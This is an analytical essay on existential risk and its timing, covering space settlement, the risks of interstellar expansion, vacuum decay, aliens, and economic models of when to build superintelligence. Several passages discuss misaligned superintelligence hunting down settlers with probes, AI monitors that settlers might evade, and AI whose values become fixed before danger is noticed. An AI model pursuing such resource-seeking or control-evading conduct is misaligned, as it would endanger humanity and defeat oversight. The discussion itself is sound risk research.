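Sagan thought every civilisation would have to settle space to survive, and Musk gives the same reason for going to Mars. Thorstad objects that settlement mainly protects people from natural disasters. Asteroids are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six overall. Eliminating natural risk would therefore remove less than a thousandth of the total.

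Engineered diseases and misaligned AI account for much of the remaining risk. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence able to control all life on Earth would probably also be able to reach a few colonists on Mars. He accepts that a civilisation many light years across might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from another star, but such a civilisation would take thousands of years to build.

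This is a strong objection to relying on settlement instead of controlling AI and pathogens, but it is weaker if they are already under control. If aligned AI cut the risk from human causes to one in a million per century, a natural risk of one in 10,000 would be a hundred times larger, and settlement could remove most of the remaining danger.

*Space settlement and the time of perils*, an online reply to Thorstad, argues that settlement could also protect people from misaligned AI. An AI or a computer virus that spreads as a signal needs somebody to receive it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might refuse all contact. If there were enough settlements, only a few would have to survive. Settlers might build their own superintelligences to keep signals out, or give up modern technology altogether.

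Readers pointed out that a hostile AI could send a killer probe, which needs no receiver, and that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Settlers on a world without breathable air also could not give up their life-support machines. The post's author answered that defenders might see a probe coming, and that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down hermits. But an AI that wanted every available resource would have an ordinary motive to do so.

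Another drawback of isolation is that isolated settlements cannot resettle one another's worlds. Three such settlements, each with a 10 percent risk of dying out per century, would have an even chance of all being gone within about 1,500 years.

### Could expansion add to the danger?

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that space settlement is an existential threat in the same category as nuclear war. According to a response in The Space Review, he concludes that people should either never settle space or wait at least several centuries, until their habits have improved. He predicts that, until travel becomes much faster, "solar space will be like the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs".

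In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Émile Torres drew on Deudney's work to explain how conflict might arise between settlers on different worlds. The settlers would evolve in different directions, and altering their own bodies and brains would speed this up. They would also develop different languages, religions and governments. Eventually they might not understand one another's intentions, or even believe that the others were conscious. Their mutual suspicion could then start a cycle like an arms race between countries.

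On Earth, a government can break this cycle by policing both sides. But if a colony 20 light years away called Earth for help, ships travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive about a century after the call. Torres thinks deterrence would fail too, because a society with a huge number of possible enemies might not know which of them had attacked it.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that Torres treats all distances alike. Signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours. Delays between nearby stars would last years or decades, and they would reach many thousands of years only across a whole galaxy. Ćirković compares the delays between nearby stars to those in ancient empires. This understates them, since a Roman governor could expect an answer within months, but people who lived for thousands of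 years might be more patient.

Ćirković also expects our distant descendants to be more peaceful, because aggression comes from natural selection, which they will have left behind. This seems too hopeful. Selection can act on machines, and agents without any inherited aggression can still fight because they have secrets or cannot trust each other's promises. Slow communication makes both problems worse.

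But distance also protects societies from each other. Those that hardly interact have little to fight about, and a distant target has time to prepare. In a discussion of Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Finnveden observed that an attacker must concentrate a lot of energy on a small, distant target, which can defend itself by moving unpredictably. He thought it less likely than not that attackers would have the advantage in space.

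### One reckless settlement among billions

Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, argues that expansion could be fatal even without a war between settlements. Some technologies might let one star system destroy all the others, by accident or on purpose, and the chance of this happening grows with the number of independent systems. Stone's examples include self-replicating machines that hunt down civilisations, and a hostile superintelligence that doesn't care about its own survival. Stone thinks the most likely motive for doing so deliberately would be a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale.

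Ord offered a simple model in a comment on Stone's post. Each century, every planet has a 10 percent chance of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation everywhere. Survivors resettle any lost planets.

| Planets | Chance of losing all of them separately | Chance that one destroys them all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 0.0001 percent | 10 percent |
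| 2 | 1 percent | 0.0002 percent | 1 percent |
| 6 | 0.0001 percent | 0.0006 percent | 0.0007 percent |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1 million | practically none | 63 percent | 63 percent |

In Ord's model, humanity is safest with six planets, which give it an even chance of lasting about 10 million years. With a million planets, it would probably not last a century. Ord chose the figures arbitrarily, so six has no special significance. More important, extra planets soon stop reducing the risk of losing every planet separately, but each one still adds to the shared risk.

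The combined risk from 100 billion settled systems would stay below 1 percent a century only if each system's risk were below one in ten trillion. Ord had long favoured a common constitution for all settlements, but had not noticed that the risk of accidents would grow with the number of settlements even if every one obeyed it. He doubts that risk grows with population in the same way, because a well-governed system can restrain its most irresponsible citizens.

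Stone concludes that catastrophe is practically certain if galaxy-wide dangers are possible, because even a tiny risk adds up over enough star systems and enough time. A reader objected that the systems' risks may not be independent. If the laws of physics or good institutions make a disaster impossible, more systems and more time add no danger, and each century without a disaster is evidence that it is impossible. Stone agreed, but asked how a civilisation could distinguish a coin that always lands on heads from one that does so 99.9999999 percent of the time. From experience alone, it couldn't tell them apart until it was too late. Still, Stone puts the chance that interstellar travel dooms the long-term future at only just over 50 percent.

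### Rules that travel with the settlers

Torres's police would arrive too late because they would have to come from somewhere else. One reader of Stone's post suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce a common set of laws. A monitor that already had these laws could stop a dangerous experiment without waiting for instructions from Earth.

Stone sets severe requirements for such a system. It would have to reach each new star no later than the settlers and resist every attempt to overthrow or evade it. It would also have to know every route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe, observe any activity that might lead to one, and be able to stop it. Stone remarks that the last three requirements more or less describe God, and thinks people would probably need a superintelligence to meet them. Such a system would be a form of lock-in, and any mistake in its original rules would spread with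 the settlers.

Using identical monitors would lower the chance that any of them fails, because a flaw they all shared would count as one risk instead of 100 billion. But each monitor could also fail on its own, because it was damaged or because settlers found a way around it. Several monitors in each system could catch most of these failures, as long as the settlers could not fool them all in the same way.

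Ord suggests that people could also limit what settlements can do. Some could contain only robots that collect energy. In others, people could live with simple technology, or in virtual worlds with no way to affect anything outside. Humanity could then use the resources of many stars without creating as many independent powers, but such a settlement would be a poor backup if nobody in it could rebuild civilisation elsewhere.

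The rules would have to be ready before the settlers left. Stone cites Metaculus forecasts with a median date of 2248 for the first human mission to another star and a 25 percent chance of one by 2116. Finnveden expects very capable AI to arrive long before interstellar settlement, which would leave plenty of time to design a solution if people can align the AI. This seems reasonable, since AI is advancing much faster than starship technology. Stone accepts that later, faster ships could probably overtake an early mission and invite its crew to join the system, but worries about what would happen if the crew refused.

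### Could someone destroy the vacuum?

Vacuum decay is the clearest example of a danger that distance would not remove. The fields that fill space may be in a "false vacuum", a state that is stable against small disturbances but has more energy than the lowest-energy state, the "true vacuum". *Destroying the universe*, an online analysis of the physics, compares vacuum decay to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. Small bubbles collapse because forming their surface takes more energy than their volume releases, but bubbles above a certain size grow. A large enough bubble of true vacuum would likewise expand, at almost the speed of light, and destroy everything it reached with practically no warning.

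Current measurements and the Standard Model, physicists' best theory of particles, together suggest that our vacuum is false. But this conclusion requires extending the theory to energies far beyond those tested in any experiment. Even if the conclusion is right, the vacuum is extremely unlikely to decay by itself over any period that matters here, so the danger would come from a civilisation that learned to trigger the decay.

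Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 105 physicists, and 20 replied. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 percent chance that the vacuum is false. Asked how likely it is that unlimited technology could trigger its decay if it is false, 11 of the 20 answered zero and five gave at least 90 percent. The paper reports an average of 18.8 percent, although the individual answers it describes imply at least 25 percent. Multiplying the two reported averages gives roughly a one-in-ten chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay.

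Some who answered zero argued that the hot early universe would already have triggered the decay if that were possible. Those at the other extreme argued that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone found the second argument persuasive, but Finnveden replied that physics can describe a black hole of $10^{100}$ kilograms, yet nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about $10^{53}$ kilograms.

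According to *Destroying the universe*, triggering the decay looks so hard because many Higgs particles would have to converge in one precise pattern. The necessary bubble might contain less than a kilojoule of energy, but random particle collisions don't produce that pattern, even at very high energies. Tiny black holes might also trigger the decay, but physicists disagree about whether they would, and making them might require engineering on the scale of a galaxy. The paper estimates a chance of about 25 percent that an advanced civilisation could trigger some form of vacuum decay. More than half of that comes from theories of quantum gravity that nobody can yet test.

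Present-day collider experiments are safe by a wide margin. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth throughout its history, and the most energetic one ever detected would produce a collision about 50 times as energetic as those in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. These natural collisions provide little evidence about the safety of a machine designed to bring many particles together at once.

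The estimates of 10 and 25 percent are not risks per century. Settlers pose no danger of vacuum decay if nobody can trigger it, but if somebody can, a civilisation spread across billions of systems would have to stop everyone in them from trying.

Stone also lists droplets of "strange matter" that convert ordinary matter on contact, changes to the constants of nature, and collisions with other universes. Stone gives most of the speculative physical dangers a 10 percent chance of being possible, mainly to express uncertainty, and says 1 percent would be more conservative, but almost no evidence supports either number.

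Ćirković calls galaxy-destroying weapons unreasonable speculation. He calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least 10 million years and as much energy as would be released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns. This is a good argument against destruction by brute force, but it doesn't apply to vacuum decay or self-replicating machines, which would spread by themselves from a small beginning.

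Spreading quickly through space might save some people from vacuum decay. *Destroying the universe* presents a model in which settlers at the outer edge survive if they travel close enough to the speed of light, because the expansion of space keeps the bubbles of decayed vacuum from catching them. If they travel more slowly, the bubbles destroy almost everything humanity has settled.

The expansion of space will also eventually make groups of galaxies independent of one another. One participant in the discussion of Stone's post estimates that in 100 to 150 billion years, nothing outside our local group of galaxies will be able to affect it. But the groups will then be unable to send each other replacements, so each group's survival will depend on its own hazard falling fast enough.

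### Alien civilisations

Stone argues that if aliens exist, humanity has no long-term future. They could build any weapon humans could, and humanity could not impose rules on them before they became powerful. Even if humanity governed itself perfectly, an alien experiment might already have started a vacuum bubble that is heading here.

This argument depends on two guesses, that galaxy-wide dangers exist and that aliens are close enough to expose us to them. One participant in the discussion cited work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, and concluded that humanity is probably alone in the observable universe. Hanson, by contrast, expects alien competitors in about a billion years. In his "grabby aliens" model, he assumes that some civilisations expand rapidly and visibly change the regions they occupy. The model covers when such civilisations appear and how they spread,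 but not whether they would be hostile or could destroy the vacuum.

Our survival shows only that no alien disaster has reached us yet. Another participant noted that the universe is 13.8 billion years old, while the Earth took only about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation. Others could have started billions of years earlier and crossed the galaxy in perhaps 100 million years. The participant suggested that either we are alone, the dangers are exaggerated, or benevolent aliens are keeping the galaxy safe. Stone answered that if aliens had already destroyed this region, nobody would be here to notice.

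A superintelligence could watch for approaching probes and fortify the solar system against them, but no telescope could give useful warning of a bubble moving at almost the speed of light. Stone suggests that once people have a reliable system of government for space, they should spread it as fast as possible, so that they can stop new alien civilisations from becoming dangerous or persuade them to cooperate. The danger from our own settlers is a reason to wait until that system is ready, but if there are aliens, they could take more of the universe the longer we wait.

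## Would an earlier superintelligence shorten the dangerous period?

The danger from wars, diseases and accidents adds up for as long as humanity is vulnerable to them, which is a more immediate reason to hurry than competition from aliens. If a superintelligence would end that danger, each year of delay leaves humanity exposed for another year. But people who build one in a hurry are more likely to build one that destroys them.

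These two dangers are the state risks and step risks that Bostrom distinguished in *Superintelligence*. An earlier superintelligence would reduce the total state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war. A delay would reduce the step risk of creating the superintelligence, which Ord calls a "transition risk", but only if people used the extra time to make the step safer.

Suppose the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, which adds up to 2.0 percent over 20 years and 9.5 percent over 100. If a superintelligence would end the state risk, getting it after 20 years instead of 100 would avoid about 7.5 percentage points of that risk. The earlier arrival would therefore lower the total risk only if it added less than about 7.5 points of step risk. For example, if the step risk were 15 percent after 20 years of preparation and 5 percent after 100, the total risk would be 16.7 percent for the early arrival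 and 14.0 percent for the late one.

If the superintelligence removes just half the state risk, the early arrival lowers the state risk over the century by only 3.7 percentage points, to 5.8 percent. After that, humanity faces a risk of 0.05 percent a year regardless of when the superintelligence arrived, and has practically no chance of lasting a million years. Hurrying can therefore make very long survival more likely only if the superintelligence ends the dangerous period.

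Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, looks for the best moment to take the step. If $k$ is the yearly state risk and $p(t)$ is the step risk after $t$ years of preparation, the chance of surviving both is

$$e^{-kt}\,(1-p(t))$$

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of preparation raises the chance of a safe launch, $1-p(t)$, by a larger proportion than the annual state risk, $k$. If the step risk, $p(t)$, starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, the best time to launch is after 29 years, when the step risk is just under 1 percent.

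Binder was surprised by how easily a step risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who want to survive should accept an even higher risk, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

### Fifty years of preparation

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a rough guess of 50 percent for the chance that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have caused an existential catastrophe. This lies between Ord's 10 percent for the century, which assumes serious work on safety, and the 90 percent or more that the paper describes as possible without any. Its guess for alignment research is that each year lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years.

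The state risks are tiny in comparison. The paper uses Ord's estimates of one in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and one in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and all other natural causes. These add up to about 0.003 percent a year, so a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

The best argument for hurrying is that an aligned superintelligence could help people through other step risks, such as those of synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Ord's estimates put the risk from everything except AI at about 7 percentage points this century, or 0.07 points a year. Even if a superintelligence would remove all of that risk, waiting 50 years would replace a 50 percent risk with one of about 4 percent.

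More generally, the paper concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if AI poses a high risk compared with all other sources, and to increase total risk if AI poses a comparatively low one. Delay could also make AI more dangerous if a war broke out, or if computing power accumulated and allowed a sudden advance when work resumed.

The guess of one point a year largely determines the result. If alignment research lowered the risk by only 0.03 points a year, hurrying would be slightly safer. The paper also assumes by definition that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate all further risks. But an aligned superintelligence might have rivals it could not control, and if it left some of the other risks in place, there would be even less reason to hurry.

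### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, recommends much shorter delays because he counts only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day. He compares creating a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence made everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old is now, that would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching one immediately, with a chance $x$ of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

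$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If the new medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

At a 97 percent risk, the average person would gain two years of life and humanity would almost certainly go extinct. Someone who cares about future generations would consider that a terrible trade.

Bostrom then allows the risk to fall over time. The table compares the delays he finds best with those that would maximise humanity's chance of long-term survival, assuming that the state risk is 0.1 percent a year and that a superintelligence would end it.

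| Yearly fall in step risk | Step risk now | Best delay for people alive today | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 20 percent | None | 79 years |
| 1 percent | 50 percent | None | 170 years |
| 10 percent | 20 percent | 8 months | 29 years |
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50 percent | 20 percent | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 3.9 years | 8 years |

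The delays differ because the average person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during each year of waiting, 25 times the assumed state risk. Most of that 2.5 percent comes from ageing and disease, which do not threaten humanity's survival. Bostrom points out that if people expected medicine to slow age-related decline by 90 percent within a few years, a 50-year wait would harm them less than a 10-year wait does now.

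Even among people alive today, those who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom's conclusion also changes if people care less about benefits in the distant future. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the best delay in the fourth row rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for another year, then slow as the easier problems run out. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who counts future generations could agree with this timing but should want a longer pause. The strategy depends on developers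 being able to study the finished system without losing control of it.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says in a note to the online version of his paper that he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but left that for future work. His results therefore do not show that an earlier superintelligence would make humanity safer.

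### How much risk is wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much existential risk people should accept in return for economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. People can stop using it at any time, after which they are safe and keep the wealth they have gained.

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. This value is about six for an average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. People should keep using the AI until this value reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this case.

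How soon that happens depends on $\gamma$, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if $\gamma$ is 1, and a quarter as much if it is 2.

| $\gamma$ | Time using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4 percent |
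| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2 percent |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the limit falls to five, below the value of a year of life, so people should stop immediately in all three cases. Jones made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, and the answer depends heavily on them.

Even a singularity that brought infinite consumption would not justify a large risk if $\gamma$ were 2 or more, because it could improve anyone's life only by a limited amount. But if AI also reduced ordinary deaths, as in Bostrom's model, people might reasonably accept a much larger risk.

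Jones's simple model assumes that a world without the new AI is perfectly safe. That makes it useful for deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for wealth, but it leaves out the main reason to want a superintelligence sooner, which is that humanity is already in danger.

### Could growth bring safety?

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, considers a world in which stopping is not safe. The yearly hazard is

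$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\, C_t^{\varepsilon} H_t^{-\beta}$$

where $C_t$ is total consumption, $H_t$ is the total output of safety goods, such as secure laboratories, and $\bar\delta$ is a constant. The exponents $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ describe how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety goods lower it. Aschenbrenner's main example sets them at 0.4 and 0.3. Doubling consumption alone then raises the hazard by 32 percent, while doubling safety goods alone lowers it by 19 percent. Doubling both raises it by 7 percent.

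If people always spent the same share of their resources on safety, growth would therefore make this world more and more dangerous. But as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and care more about staying alive to enjoy what they have, so they shift workers and scientists into safety. The hazard eventually falls, even if people have no special concern for distant generations.

Aschenbrenner calls this rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, economists' name for a similar pattern in pollution. Whether the curve appears depends on the exponents and on $\gamma$.

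| Condition | Hazard if safety's share stays fixed | Hazard if people divide resources optimally |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ is below $\beta$ | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |
| $\varepsilon$ is moderately above $\beta$, and $\gamma$ is above 1 | Grows without limit | Can rise at first, then falls towards zero |
| $\varepsilon$ is moderately above $\beta$, and $\gamma$ is 1 or less | Grows without limit | Never falls fast enough for permanent survival |
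| $\varepsilon$ is far above $\beta$ | Grows without limit | Catastrophe is inevitable |

The boundary between "moderately" and "far" depends on how productive research is. Catastrophe is inevitable if $(\varepsilon-\beta)/\beta$ exceeds a measure of research productivity that economists put between 0.5 and 2. In the main example, the ratio is one-third, which is below that range, so catastrophe is not inevitable. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.75 and $\beta$ were 0.45, the ratio would be two-thirds, and catastrophe would be inevitable if research productivity were at the low end of the range. Aschenbrenner calls this case "surprisingly possible".

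Aschenbrenner simulated a world where the annual risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1 percent today, and found that humanity had a 19.3 percent chance of long-term survival. Doubling population growth from 1 to 2 percent for 30 years, which speeds up economic growth in this model, raised that chance to 20.8 percent. Faster growth increased the annual risk at first, and people living hundreds of years later would still have thought it a mistake. But the annual risk also began to fall sooner, which reduced the total risk.

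Only a lasting increase in wealth had this effect. A 40-year boom followed by 40 years without population growth lowered the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points, because it added danger without making later generations richer.

*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, an online critique, calls the hazard equation a vast simplification and finds the conclusions "not very robust". The whole curve may span hundreds or thousands of years, so nobody can check it against history.

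### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that the model does not support the time of perils hypothesis. Aschenbrenner models the danger as a result of consumption, which is reasonable for climate change. But engineered pathogens and misaligned AI come from technology, and a society could develop both while consuming very little. Safety research can also be dangerous, as when scientists make a pathogen to study defences against it. And real societies do not divide their resources optimally.

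Aschenbrenner concedes the last point. Protection from extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. According to Ord, the world was spending only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. That figure leaves out a lot of spending and regulation that reduces the risk indirectly.

A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) largely answers the objection about consumption. The hazard is now

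$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\, A_t^{\alpha} x_t^{\beta}$$

where $A_t$ is the level of technology and $x_t$ is the share of possible consumption that people do not give up for safety. Technology itself is now dangerous, since the hazard rises with $A_t$ unless people make sacrifices. The hazard still rises and then falls to zero if $\beta$ is greater than both $\alpha$ and 1, and $\gamma$ is greater than 1. But sacrifices always reduce the risk in this model, so it does not answer the objection that work on safety can be dangerous.

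Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example also starts from a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap in technology worth ten years of growth raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If an early superintelligence caused the leap, a one-time risk of catastrophe from making it of just over 1 percent would cancel the benefit.

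A superintelligence might do far more for safety than ten years of ordinary growth, and if so, it would justify a larger step risk. But that benefit would have to come from its ability to protect people, because growth alone improves safety so little.

### When change outruns institutions

Faster growth helps in these models partly because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. A reader discussing *Existential risk and economic growth* doubted this way of thinking about the danger. The reader expected the hazard to drop almost to zero if growth stopped for 1,000 years, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies.

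Danger may come from making new inventions, as in Bostrom's urn, rather than from having old ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by letting the yearly hazard depend on the speed of progress, raised to a power $\zeta$. Suppose that a century of progress at the normal pace carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year, or 9.5 percent in total. If people made the same progress in a decade and did nothing more to protect themselves, the total risk would depend on $\zeta$.

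| $\zeta$ | Risk per year at ten times the speed | Total risk over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 1 | 1 percent | 9.6 percent |
| 2 | 10 percent | 65 percent |

When $\zeta$ is 1, speed makes almost no difference, as with draws from the urn. Speed is harmful if $\zeta$ is greater than 1, for example because people have less time to prepare for each invention.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century's progress in a decade makes it a serious possibility that technology will outpace diplomacy. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, 13 years after scientists discovered the danger to the ozone layer. If technology had advanced ten times as fast and diplomacy had not, those 13 years would have brought 130 years' worth of technological change.

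Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration makes catastrophe certain. Safety policies improve over time regardless of technology, and the hazard is $A_t/(1+t)^2$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, that chance is zero, because the hazard falls too slowly for its total over time to be finite.

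They reply that people who can choose their policies will adjust them when progress speeds up. Greater wealth makes safety more affordable, and the prospect of a better future makes survival more valuable even before the wealth arrives. Some precautions also protect against many dangers. Testing sewage for new diseases is equally useful however many laboratories are working on pathogens, although each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. If people respond in the best possible way, faster progress can reduce the total risk even when $\zeta$ is somewhat greater than 1.

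Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude, in the abstract of a 2025 version of their paper, that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation in a world that already has nuclear weapons. It is a much weaker argument for compressing a century of growth into a decade, because a government that wants more safety still needs time to inspect laboratories or negotiate a treaty.

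People might also lose the ability to respond. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is increasing existential risk, the AI may underestimate the danger and fail to reduce it. In that case, the Kuznets curve would never turn down. A modest delay could help people avoid this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that if transformative AI may come soon, even several years of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

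### Limits on the pace of AI

Slowing down has dangers too. Bostrom warns that a pause might drive AI development into secret military projects or less cooperative countries, or create an enforcement system that later turned totalitarian. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. He prefers that a leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He thinks current leads are only a few months, however, so such a pause would be short.

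Limiting research effort would also gain little time while the resources for research are growing quickly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for the delay from devoting a smaller share of those resources to AI research. If the resources double every year, halving the share delays any milestone by less than a year. To gain ten years, developers would have to cut the share to less than a thousandth of its original level. A delay of several decades, like the longer ones in the table of best delays, would therefore require them to stop the resources from growing or halt the research almost completely.
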